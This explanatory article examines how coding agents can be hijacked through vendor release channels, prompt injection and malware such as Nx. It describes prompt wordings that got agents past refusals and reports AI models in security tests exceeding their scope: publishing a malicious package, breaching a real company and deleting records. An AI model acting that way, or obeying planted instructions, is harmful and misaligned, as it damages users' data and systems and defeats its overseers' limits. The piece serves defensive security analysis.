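# Could coding agents on personal computers be turned into weapons by their vendors or by attackers?

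## How a coding agent on a personal computer works and who can give it orders

A coding agent is a program in which an AI model reads files, edits them and runs commands to complete a programming task. Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are among the best known. The user types a request in plain language, and the agent may work on it for a few minutes or for hours.

A coding agent on a personal computer usually has two parts, a client and a model. The client runs on the user's computer, sends text to the model, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The model normally runs on servers elsewhere. The vendor, the company that makes and updates the client, often runs the model as well.

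Like coding agents, older programming tools run commands and come from outside companies. But a compiler does much the same thing every time, as its makers decided in advance. A coding agent's next action depends on how a model responds to whatever text reaches it, and many people besides the owner can supply some of that text. Some of them can also change the client's code.

### The loop

Suppose a developer's project has one failing test, which is an automated check that some piece of code gives the right result. The developer types "fix the failing test". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses almost the same example, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the traffic between OpenAI's client and server in some detail. Claude Code and Codex follow the same cycle, though they differ in their particulars.

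First, the Codex client combines the developer's four words with the name of the working folder, a description of the permissions in force, any standing instructions it finds in files on the computer, and a list of tools the model may call. The most important tool runs shell commands, the typed commands developers use to operate a computer. The client sends all this text to the server, which arranges it, adds its own system message and runs the model on the result.

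The model returns either a finished answer or a request for an action. In this case, it returns a request to run the tests. The client checks the request against its permission rules and, if they allow it, runs the tests and adds the output, including the error report, to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation to the server again. The next requests might be to search for the function named in the error, open a file, change two lines in it, and run the tests again. When the model returns a message with no request, such as a note that the test now passes, the cycle stops and the developer can type again. Bolin notes that a single turn of this kind can include hundreds of actions.

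The model only produces text. The client, a program written by the vendor, turns some of that text into actions and contains the permission check. The error report and the source files reach the model in the same conversation as the developer's request. Codex labels each message with a role to show its priority, from system (highest) through developer and user to assistant. Models learn to respect these labels, but nothing enforces them, so a sentence inside a source file can still work as an instruction. Long tasks can also weaken the owner's instructions, because when a conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, the client replaces it with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

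The permission check takes several forms. A permission prompt is a request for the user to approve an action before the client carries it out. Anthropic's security documentation describes a manual mode in which Claude Code needs the user's approval to edit a file or run any command outside a short read-only list. By November 2026, however, terminal sessions usually started in "auto mode", where a second AI model automatically approves or blocks most actions in the user's place. Some setups approve every action automatically. According to GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools*, its command-line agent does this in "headless" mode, which runs without a person at the screen.

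A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on the files and network addresses a program can reach, even after somebody has approved the command. For this reason, Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* treats approvals and sandboxing as separate layers. A sandbox needs to limit both files and network access. Anthropic points out that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send the user's keys away, and that without file limits, it could tamper with the system to regain network access. Some of an agent's tools may also run outside the sandbox. Anthropic states that Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the client's file tools or add-ons, and Bolin reports that Codex does not sandbox add-on tools either.

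### The rights of the logged-in user

Operating systems assign rights by account. A program that a user starts gets that user's rights, and so does every program it starts in turn. The blog post *Your coding agent has your keys* points out that the operating system treats a coding agent as one more process belonging to the user. File permissions do not distinguish a command the agent ran from one the user typed. Agents get this much power by default, and giving them less takes extra work. The default is also convenient, since an agent that installs packages, runs tests and saves changes needs most of the rights a developer needs for the same job. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command the user could run.

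GitLab's agent has file tools that stay within the project, but its shell commands can open files anywhere on the machine, including those the project deliberately excludes. It can also read the session's environment variables, which are named values that a command-line session passes to the programs it starts. Developers often keep keys in these variables, and the agent can read all of them except three of GitLab's own tokens. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools access anything outside the folder where it started, but Anthropic says a command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can.

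An agent can reach other systems through the credentials on a computer, which are the passwords, keys and access tokens that open those systems. On Linux, Claude Code keeps its own access keys in a file that only the user's account can open. This keeps out other people who share the computer, but not the agent or the programs it starts, because they run under the same account. A developer's credentials may open code repositories, cloud servers and package registries, the public libraries from which other programmers download software. Gumbley and Ryan's *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* calls developers' machines a long-standing weak point. Developers work with elevated rights and put components straight into production systems, so malicious code that gets onto their machines can spread widely.

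An ordinary account normally cannot replace parts of the operating system without an administrator's password, but the documents, keys and source code that a thief would want are mostly stored in the account. Some of the damage would also be hard to reverse. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can restore it, but these copies cannot undo changes to databases and other remote systems.

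### Who can steer it

The owner gives the agent orders through typed requests, standing instruction files and permission settings. On a work computer, the employer can also set policies, for instance to turn off Claude Code's auto mode.

The vendor can influence the agent in several ways. It writes the client and delivers new versions through a release channel, such as a package registry or automatic updates. Whoever controls that channel can put code on users' machines in the vendor's name, so the channel is valuable to outsiders too. A client may also fetch settings from the vendor's servers that change its behaviour without a new version. The vendor usually also runs the model and writes part of its input. In Codex, the server supplies the system message, which has the highest priority. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that if the model follows a rule they never wrote, such as adding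 a credit line to a saved change, the rule may have come from text the client inserted.

Anyone who writes material the agent reads, such as source files, web pages, bug reports or error messages, may also be able to give it orders through prompt injection. A prompt injection is text planted in such material and written so that the model takes it for an instruction. To fix one failing test, an agent may read an error report and several files that the developer has not looked at, and in a project with outside contributors, strangers may have written some of them. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, which grew out of a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, traces successful attacks to agents that both have too many rights and treat untrusted material as trusted. It advises designers to assume that an attacker can control the model's requests.

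Makers of add-ons can supply both text that the model reads and code that runs. An MCP server is an add-on program that gives an agent extra tools, such as one for querying a database, through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The tools' descriptions go into the text the model reads, while the server runs as a separate program. Bolin mentions that a server can change its list of tools mid-conversation, so the tools a user reviewed at installation may not be the ones in use later. Anthropic checks connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but it does not audit the security of any MCP server. Snowflake, a data company with its own coding agent, tells users that third-party extensions run with the same privileges as the client. Gumbley and Ryan also point to rules files, which contain standing instructions for how an agent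 behaves and can carry planted text like any other file.

Other programs on the machine can give the agent orders too. A program running under the same account can edit the agent's instruction files, or start the agent and give it a request with nobody watching. Such runs can skip some checks. Anthropic noted in August 2026 that Claude Code doesn't ask whether the user trusts a new folder when it runs non-interactively. A malicious program with the user's rights could do the damage itself, but it would need its own method for finding what is valuable on an unfamiliar computer, while an agent can work that out as it goes. Gumbley and Ryan also expect monitoring tools to struggle to pick out malicious activity amid an agent's normal back-and-forth.

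Someone who can rewrite the client has more control over the agent than someone who can only plant text for the model to read. The model may ignore planted text, and if it doesn't, the client's permission check can still block the resulting action. Rewriting the client avoids both obstacles, because the permission check is part of the client and the new code can act without the model.

### What counts as a weapon

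A coding agent becomes a weapon when someone uses it for a harmful purpose that its owner has not agreed to. The agent might harm the owner by sending private files and credentials to an attacker, or by destroying them. It might also use the owner's computer, network connection and credentials to break into other people's systems. Or it might insert malicious code into a product or package that the owner ships under their own name, and the code could then reach many people the owner has never met.

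Attackers can also open an account and run their own agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and got into a few. Anthropic assessed that the Chinese state backed the group. This is a serious problem but a different one, because the attackers did not need to take over an agent installed on someone else's computer.

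How much a hijacked agent could do depends on the model behind it, and in 2026 several models broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases from security tests, in which a single Claude model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run. Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. After many failed attempts to register an account, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed the package before PyPI removed it within the hour. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.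 A third model, which Anthropic had not released, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models used basic techniques in these three cases, such as exploiting weak passwords, yet the two victims Anthropic had reached by July had noticed nothing. That month, OpenAI's models carried out a more difficult attack, escaping from a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

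The break-ins happened during tests, and neither a vendor nor an attacker intended them. In the four Claude cases, the prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic ships with its products. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately switched on internet access for a separate test of Mythos 5. In that test, the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

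In July Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It changed its view by September, after finding that the models tended to read the evidence in ways that let them carry on. In replays of the Mythos 5 run, researchers inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the conversation, but in only 40 per cent when three of the model's own turns came after it. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to attack anything. This is more reassuring about accidents than about hijacking, since a hijacker may give exactly that instruction. Anthropic estimates that the automatic reviewer in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents the company examined in depth.

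## How attackers published through the makers of Amazon Q and Cline

Many people let their coding agents update automatically, and few read the code in a new version before running it. An attacker who gets into a vendor's release channel can therefore reach many users at once. Outsiders got into the release channels for Amazon Q Developer in July 2025 and Cline in February 2026.

Both vendors develop their clients in public on GitHub, a website where programmers share source code. Anyone can report a problem by opening an "issue" or propose a change by sending a "pull request". Outsiders normally cannot change the code or publish a release, but the vendors' automated systems can. In both cases, the intruder gained access by stealing a key from one of those systems.

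### Amazon Q Developer, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. One form of it is an extension for Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. According to SC Media, users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times across all versions.

AWS built the extension with its own service, CodeBuild. When somebody sent a pull request, CodeBuild could automatically build the project with the proposed change, so a stranger's code could run on the build system before anyone at AWS had approved it. The build system also held an access token for the GitHub repository that contained the source code. AWS explained in *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild* (2025) that code in a pull request could read this token from the system's memory. The token was useful to a thief because it allowed changes to the source code, which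 anyone could already read. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) describes the token as "inappropriately scoped", meaning that it had permissions it should not have had.

Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* traces what happened next through a public archive of GitHub activity. On the morning of Sunday 13 July, a GitHub user filed a complaint calling Amazon Q deceptive and useless. About twelve hours later, the same user made two changes to the repository. The first put the hostile material in a backup file outside the main code. The second, twenty minutes later, altered the packaging script to fetch this file and build it into the extension. The script did so only when AWS prepared a version for release, so test builds looked normal. The intruder had also copied the second change's description from another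 contributor's harmless change. AWS released the result as version 1.84.0 at 20:29 UTC on 17 July.

The intruder designed the planted code to start a second program, Amazon's command-line agent, with every tool approved in advance so that no permission prompt would appear. The code would then ask the agent, in plain English, to return the computer to roughly its factory condition by deleting the user's files, and to use any AWS credentials on the machine to delete stored data, servers and user accounts in the cloud. The agent was also supposed to log the deletions in a file on the computer. The planted code had no deletion routine of its own, as a conventional wiper (a program that destroys data) would, so the agent would have to work out the steps. Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, remarked that this was a prompt and not clever malware.

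AWS removed the altered script late on 18 July and released version 1.85.0 at 03:58 UTC on 19 July, so the tainted version had been current for about 31 hours. Three people reviewed the removal. Zenity Labs found this unusual for the project, which suggests that AWS already knew the alteration was hostile.

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Information Engineering reported the weakness in CodeBuild, and AWS says it discovered the intrusion while investigating. Quinn believes AWS acted only because a journalist had asked questions. Nearly five days passed between the repair and the first public notice.

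Sources disagree about the date of that notice. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* gives 19 July, the day 1.85.0 came out. AWS's own bulletin is timestamped 6 p.m. Pacific time on 23 July, and The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* also reports that AWS issued no advisory until that evening. AWS therefore published the bulletin about eleven hours after 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* broke the story. A former AWS manager told The Information that the lack of communication was arguably a bigger mistake than the malicious code.

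AWS also changed its description of the incident. In the first version of its bulletin, AWS wrote that somebody had "attempted" an unapproved code change, and that the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users". By 25 July it acknowledged that the malicious code had gone out with the extension and told users to stop using version 1.84.0. It still maintained that customers had suffered no harm, because the intruder's syntax error had kept the code from working.

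The intruder explained the failure differently. They told 404 Media that they had sent a pull request from a random account in late June and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". According to PC Gamer, they also claimed that the wiper was "designed to be defective", to see whether Amazon would publicly admit its poor security.

AWS shipped the planted code, and it ran. Wiz's *CodeBreach*, by a cloud security company's research team, found that the code executed on users' machines before failing, and The Stack reports the same. AWS called it "unsuccessful in executing". The public vulnerability record, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, reconciles the two descriptions. The code started when the user launched the extension, but an error stopped its call to the command-line agent, so the agent never got the request.

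Quinn objected that AWS could not know whether any customer had lost data, since the log of deletions would have been on the customers' own computers. This was fair on 23 July, when AWS had given little evidence for its claim. The syntax error, which was in every copy of version 1.84.0, is much better evidence, because AWS could tell from it, without inspecting anyone's computer, that the call would fail.

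It is harder to tell whether the intruder made the error on purpose. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told The Stack that the attacker was sophisticated and had waited for a Sunday, disguised the change and kept the hostile text separate from the script that fetched it. Someone that careful could well have broken the wiper deliberately. But the text went only into release builds, so the intruder may never have seen it run in one, and they had an obvious reason to say afterwards that they had meant no harm.

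Bargury was more worried that an intruder with the same access but less desire for attention could have put a backdoor on the machine of every developer who used the affected tools. AWS says the intruder gained access to two repositories, one for its Visual Studio Code tools and one for a kit used by .NET programmers. Bargury asked AWS to publish the pull requests behind the theft, the token's exact permissions, and how long its repositories had been vulnerable. Zenity Labs found no trace of the late-June pull request under the intruder's account name, and The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be removing public evidence from GitHub.

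### Cline, January and February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent from a start-up of the same name. Users can install it as an editor extension or as a command-line program from npm, the main package registry for JavaScript. By early 2026, the company said it had reached five million installs.

On 21 December 2025, Cline began using an AI agent to sort and answer the issues that people opened on its GitHub page. The agent was based on Claude and could run shell commands. Each issue's title went straight into the model's prompt, so anyone with a GitHub account could try a prompt injection by writing it in a title. In its *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline compares this to giving every GitHub user shell access.

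The triage agent could not change Cline's source code, but it shared storage with another automated job, which published a test version of Cline every night and held the keys for doing so. An intruder who controlled the agent could get those keys by leaving tampered files in the shared storage for the publishing job to pick up. The same keys could publish Cline's ordinary releases, because the registries did not separate those from test versions.

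The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness in late December. As he recounts in *Clinejection* (2026), he reported it on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting system and by email, wrote again a week later, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January and tried a last time on 7 February. He received only a ticket number in reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage agent within half an hour.

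By then someone else had already exploited the weakness. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue of 28 January whose title contained an instruction for the triage agent. The wording closely followed Khan's tests, which he had run on a public copy of Cline's repository. Whoever opened the issue closed it after about five minutes and retitled it "user error". Over the next few days, Cline's nightly publishing job failed in an unusual way. Khan recognised the failure because a tool he had released to demonstrate such attacks causes the same one.

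When Cline replaced its credentials on 9 February, it deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one kept working. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held valid credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token. It had relied on a management page that showed no active tokens, but npm did not list the exposed token there.

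At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, an intruder used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Cline later compared it with the previous release and found that the program itself was byte-for-byte identical. The intruder had changed the version number and added one command, which npm ran during installation to install another AI agent, OpenClaw.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Earlier releases had come from Cline's automated system and carried provenance, a cryptographic record that links a package to its source code and the system that built it. Version 2.3.0 came from a user account and had no such record, yet it remained the current version for almost eight hours. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 19:23 UTC, marked 2.3.0 as unfit for use seven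 minutes later, and revoked the right token.

In that time, version 2.3.0 was downloaded about 4,000 times. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports 418,545 downloads of the package over the preceding month, or about 4,600 in an average eight hours. The intruder therefore didn't need to trick anyone into downloading the package, because enough people already did so routinely. Some of the downloads probably went to automated build systems, so the number of personal computers that received OpenClaw without the user requesting it may be well below 4,000. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

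### What OpenClaw did on those machines

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Krebs on Security (2026) says it is most useful with access to the user's whole digital life, including email, files and chat programs, and that it is designed to act without waiting for a request. Likhith considers it exceptionally dangerous when installed without the user's consent. When fully set up, it runs a background service that continues after restarts, can execute commands, and can read the keys and passwords the user can access.

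Plate found that the Cline release installed OpenClaw without installing or starting its background service, and advised users to remove the program but not to bother replacing their credentials. A commenter on LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) added that OpenClaw does nothing until someone gives it keys for an AI model, which the installation command did not do. OpenClaw therefore probably went unused on most of the affected computers. Krebs on Security's description of thousands of rogue copies with full system access overstates what happened, though it describes what a working copy could have done.

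Cline considers OpenClaw legitimate software and says the release delivered no malicious code. It rated the incident low in severity, while Bargury thought the severity was the highest possible. Cline's rating fits the harm done but understates the danger. The installation command ran with the rights of whoever installed the update, and the intruder could just as easily have used it to fetch a program that steals passwords. The timing also limited the damage. Until 9 February, the exposed keys included those for Cline's editor extension, which many more people use. If the intruder had published earlier, they might have reached those users too.

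It is unclear why anyone would go to this trouble to install a harmless program. Bargury thinks the intruder was a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in the hope of a reward. A day before posting the hostile issue, the same account had tried a related trick on a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. Plate thought the release seemed more like a prank, and LWN's readers mostly agreed.

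Cline checked every version it published through its four release channels between 21 December and 17 February, and found no other unauthorised release. It said it had compared packages with the source code and matched releases to its records, which was far more detail than AWS gave about its own investigation. However, six days before the attack, Cline had mistakenly assured Khan that all the old tokens no longer worked.

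### What a trusted update gave the intruders

The two attacks used AI agents at different stages. At Amazon, stealing the token required no AI, but the intruder wanted an agent on the user's computer to do the damage. At Cline, the intruder got in by misleading the vendor's own agent, then used an ordinary installation command on users' machines. Matt Moore, of the security company Chainguard, told The Stack that AI was the bait in the Amazon case and that the real problem was careless handling of credentials. He is right about how the intruder got in, but his explanation leaves out the deletion plan, which relied on an agent that already had access to a user's files and cloud accounts. Malware in the build tool Nx relied on installed agents in much the same way soon afterwards.

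Reading permission prompts carefully would not have made users safer in either case. The command that installed OpenClaw ran before Cline's client started, and the code in Amazon Q would have switched the prompts off. Users who stayed on an older version avoided both releases, but they could not have known in advance which version to avoid. Because the updates came from the right publisher through the usual channel, the intruders did not need the fake websites and misleading emails that malware often depends on.

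Outsiders raised the alarm in both cases. The Chinese researchers found the weakness that exposed Amazon's token, and Khan warned Cline 47 days before the unauthorised release. Neither intruder tried hard to stay hidden after the update was released. The one at Amazon went to the press, and the one at Cline installed a well-known program under its own name. The hostile change to Amazon Q had been in a public repository for four days before AWS released it, so a less conspicuous payload might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

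### What the vendors changed

AWS replaced the stolen token and made it harder for code in a build to read the build system's memory. It also advised customers not to automatically build pull requests from people they do not trust, because a build gives the contributor's code access to whatever the build system can reach.

In August 2025, researchers at Wiz got around these measures. Four other AWS repositories limited automatic builds to approved contributors, but two missing characters in the rule let the researchers bypass the limit. They then took a token from a process that the new memory protection did not cover. The token gave them full control of AWS's JavaScript toolkit, which Wiz found in 66 per cent of cloud environments. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) confirms that an outsider could have gained administrative rights over the four repositories.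 AWS corrected the rule within 48 hours, strengthened the memory protection in September, and added an option to require approval before a stranger's build runs. It searched its logs and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw. Wiz still considers the approval step the stronger safeguard, because the credentials remain in the build system's memory. AWS has since had to fix other weaknesses in Amazon Q, including one in June 2026 that involved hostile project files rather than tampered releases.

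Cline removed its triage agents and stopped letting jobs that handle publishing keys share storage with other jobs. When it replaces a credential, it now tests whether the old one still works. It also promised a formal process for handling security reports and brought in outside firms to review its systems.

Cline's most important change was to publish to npm only through an approved automated system that uses short-lived credentials, and it now keeps no long-lived npm tokens. It had already adopted this method, called "trusted publishing", but Plate found from the package records that it had apparently left the older method, which used long-lived tokens, switched on, so a stolen token still worked.

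This would have stopped the February release, but it means trusting the automated system instead. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of a programming tool that all carried valid provenance. Adebayo's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (October 2026) reports a flaw in trusted publishing itself, which had exposed packages with some 10 million downloads. Cline's intruder had probably run code inside the nightly publishing job, because the keys were there. An attacker there might have tampered with a release while the job was building it, and that release could have carried a genuine provenance record. StepSecurity would then not have seen the unusual account or the missing record that made the February release stand out.

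People also get vendors' clients through channels the vendors don't run. On 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace of the code editor Cursor offered tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, as *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports. An Anthropic employee said that the versions on Anthropic's own channels were unaffected. Cursor removed the extension, as Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) describes.

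This time, the extension sent details of the computer to the attacker, added a key for remote login and set itself up to keep running, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026). It also tried to open a hidden connection through which an outsider could reach the machine, Arghire reports in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

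## The Nx malware that put installed agents to work

On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a free tool that programmers use to build and test large JavaScript projects. A script in these versions looked for coding agents from three vendors on the computer and used them to search it for valuable files. Unlike the intruders at Amazon and Cline, this attacker did not break into the agents' own release channels.

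### How the attacker got in

On 21 August, Nx's developers added an automated check of pull request titles to their public GitHub repository. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) mentions an estimate that Claude Code wrote the check. It inserted each title into a shell command without preventing the title itself from running as a command, so a stranger could run code on Nx's build system. That code could also change the repository, partly because Nx still had an old GitHub default that allowed automated jobs to do so. GitHub had tightened the default for new repositories in February 2023 but left existing ones unchanged.

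The maintainers removed the check from the main copy of the code soon after someone pointed out the danger. According to *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), they did not see how the check could expose any secrets, since it had access to none. But an older copy of the code in the same repository probably still contained the check, and the attacker used it to start a different job, which published Nx. On 24 August, the attacker altered that job to send Nx's npm publishing token to an outside address.

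The first malicious version appeared on npm at about 22:32 UTC on 26 August. Over the next two hours, the attacker published 19 versions of eight packages. A user raised the alarm at 00:30, and two more versions came out seven minutes later. Accounts of the attack's length range from four to five hours, because npm removed the malicious versions of the main package at 02:44 but the maintainers did not shut the attacker out until 03:52. Some versions of related packages stayed up until 10:20.

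Like Cline's unauthorised release six months later, the malicious versions had no provenance record. In *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account, Strumpflohner points out that npm installs packages without one anyway, and he puts Nx's installs at about 6 million a week. Some victims had not chosen to install Nx that night and had only opened Visual Studio Code. Each time it started, Nx's extension for the editor looked up the latest version number by downloading and running that version.

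The maintainers have since moved to trusted publishing. A person must now approve each release with a second login factor. The maintainers also approve every automated job that an outside contributor's change would start.

### What the script did

The script ran during installation and stopped at once if the computer used Windows. On Macs and Linux machines, it copied the environment variables and the user's npm credentials and obtained a GitHub access token from GitHub's command-line program, none of which required AI.

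The script also looked for Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q's command-line agent. It started each one it found with approvals switched off and gave it a prompt to search the computer and write a list of file locations. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) explains that the script then opened the listed files itself and copied their contents. This made the request look less like theft, since the agents did not have to send anything. Most versions of the prompt also told them to leave the files' contents alone.

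The script then used the stolen GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's own account and uploaded everything there. The attacker needed no server that investigators could trace, but anyone else could download the data. If the victim was not logged in to GitHub's command-line program, the upload failed and the data stayed on the computer. For this reason, nobody knows how many people ran the malware.

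The script also changed the user's settings so that opening a new terminal window would try to shut the computer down. This was an odd choice for a thief, because it gave victims a reason to investigate.

### What the attacker stole

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports more than 1,700 users whose secrets became public. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, found 2,349 different credentials in 1,079 of the repositories, and about half of those credentials still worked. GitHub hid the repositories at 09:05 UTC on 27 August, but this did not cancel the credentials inside them. On the morning of 28 August, almost 90 per cent of the leaked GitHub tokens that Wiz examined were still valid.

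In a second wave that began that evening, attackers used the tokens to log in to victims' accounts, rename their private repositories and make them public. Wiz counts at least 480 affected accounts, two-thirds of them belonging to organisations, and more than 6,700 repositories. GitGuardian counts 10,767 repositories and found 82,901 credentials in them, of which 11,168 worked. By that count, the second wave exposed about ten times as many working credentials as the first. GitHub cancelled most of the stolen tokens by the evening of 30 August. A day later, attackers used two compromised accounts to publish over 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation.

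Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an attack on one company that began when an employee opened a code editor with the Nx extension. Within 72 hours, the attackers had used the employee's GitHub token to gain full administrator rights over the company's AWS account. They copied stored files, shut down live servers and databases, and made the company's internal repositories public.

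A diagram in that report shows AI helping the malware find the keys, but the text mentions only an attempted search. The script collected GitHub and npm keys without help from an agent, so the attackers could probably have done the same damage even if the employee had never installed one.

### How much the agents contributed

Many victims had no agent for the script to use. Wiz found at least one of the three on about half of the affected machines, most often Claude Code, while GitGuardian found at least one on 33 per cent. Installed agents did not always start, either. Some accounts had run out of credit or had broken logins, and Claude Code could skip approvals only if the user had already accepted that mode.

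The agents that did start often refused. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, according to Wiz, and Amazon Q, which used Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because it was restricted to the project folder by default. Many other searches by all three agents covered only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

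In GitGuardian's data, the script tried to use an agent on 366 computers, but only 95 of them produced the list. Wiz, with a different sample, found that the agents' searches had led to 20,000 leaked files across 250 cases. Those files contained fewer than 100 working credentials, mostly for AI services and cloud platforms, while the leak as a whole contained more than 2,000. Wiz found no sign that the attacker had obtained any cryptocurrency, although the earliest prompt was mainly a search for wallets.

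The attacker kept rewriting the prompt during the attack. McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, identified four versions and ran each on a Mac with Claude Code and Gemini CLI.

| First published (UTC) | What the prompt asked for | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August, 22:31 | Cryptocurrency wallets, keys and similar files, by name | Always refused | Always worked |
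| 26 August, 23:54 | Text files in general, supposedly for an authorised security test | Always worked | Worked about half the time |
| 27 August, 00:17 | Configuration and other text files, with no reason given | Worked in 2 of 10 runs | Never worked |
| 27 August, 00:37 | Configuration files on a Linux computer, leaving out source code | Worked about half the time | Worked about half the time |

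The results are rough because they come from one computer and a few runs. They also conflict with Wiz's finding that presenting the task as a security test led to refusals on victims' machines. Wiz's evidence probably deserves more weight because it comes from the attack itself, but it doesn't include a refusal rate for each prompt.

A successful run was not necessarily useful to the attacker. With the security-test wording, Claude listed 181,071 files, which McCarty describes as potentially containing credentials. But the folders Claude reported searching were mostly system folders and did not include the user's home folder, where developers tend to keep their keys. The last prompt told the agent it was on a Linux machine, and Claude then skipped several Mac-specific folders. By GitGuardian's count, 85 per cent of the infected computers were Macs. McCarty concludes that the attacker was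 testing the prompts on real victims.

The attacker might have done better with an ordinary search program. The wallet prompt was a list of folders and file names, and Gemini handled it by running a standard search command, which the script could have run itself. But when that command failed because the Mac did not support some of its options, Gemini rewrote it and tried again. Wiz considers this flexibility one reason to use AI in malware, along with the chance of evading security tools that look for familiar code. An agent is less reliable, though, because more things can go wrong.

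GitGuardian calls the refusals an unintentional but valuable security control, and they did protect some people. But they are a weak defence if the same model always refuses one wording and usually accepts another, because an attacker can keep rewording the request. The agents' small contribution to the August 2025 attack is also a poor guide to what a hijacked agent could do now, because newer models broke into live systems during tests in 2026.

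### Whether it was the first

Kurmi calls the attack the first known case of its kind in his summary, but "one of the first" in the body of his article. Gooding and colleagues and Snyk also use the more cautious wording, which is more accurate because the intruder at Amazon had tried to use an installed agent six weeks earlier.

That attempt failed, so the Nx malware seems to be the first publicly known case in which installed agents carried out an attacker's instructions on victims' computers.

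### Later malware

The most similar later attack, in February 2026, used an editor extension for Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. grith's *AI Agent Backdoors Trivy Security Scanner, Weaponizes a VS Code Extension* attributes the attack to an AI agent called hackerbot-claw, which took over Trivy's GitHub repository within 44 minutes of first contact. It then used a stolen token to publish two malicious versions of the extension on OpenVSX, a marketplace for editor extensions.

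These versions started Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Kiro in their most permissive modes. According to Robert, the prompt in the first release was about 2,000 words long and told the agents to collect credentials and send them out through every available channel. The Nx script did the copying and uploading itself, but in these versions the agents were meant to do the whole job. The 28 February release gave them a more specific task, to write up their findings and upload them to a GitHub repository with a set name.

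Pillar Security writes as though the developers' own assistants had carried out the theft, but the official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, states only that the code was designed to use them this way. Robert reports that the extension was available for about 34 hours and that no public repository with the expected name exists. The second release may therefore have stolen little or nothing. The missing repository is weaker evidence about the first release, which could have sent data somewhere else.

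Other attackers have used installed agents differently. Endor Labs describes npm malware that adds a rogue MCP server to Claude Code, Cursor and other agents, then uses prompt injection to make them read the user's keys. Tenable found that the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, which spreads through package registries, edits the agents' configuration files so that the malware runs every time the developer starts a session. This reverses the Nx method, in which the malware ran the agents.

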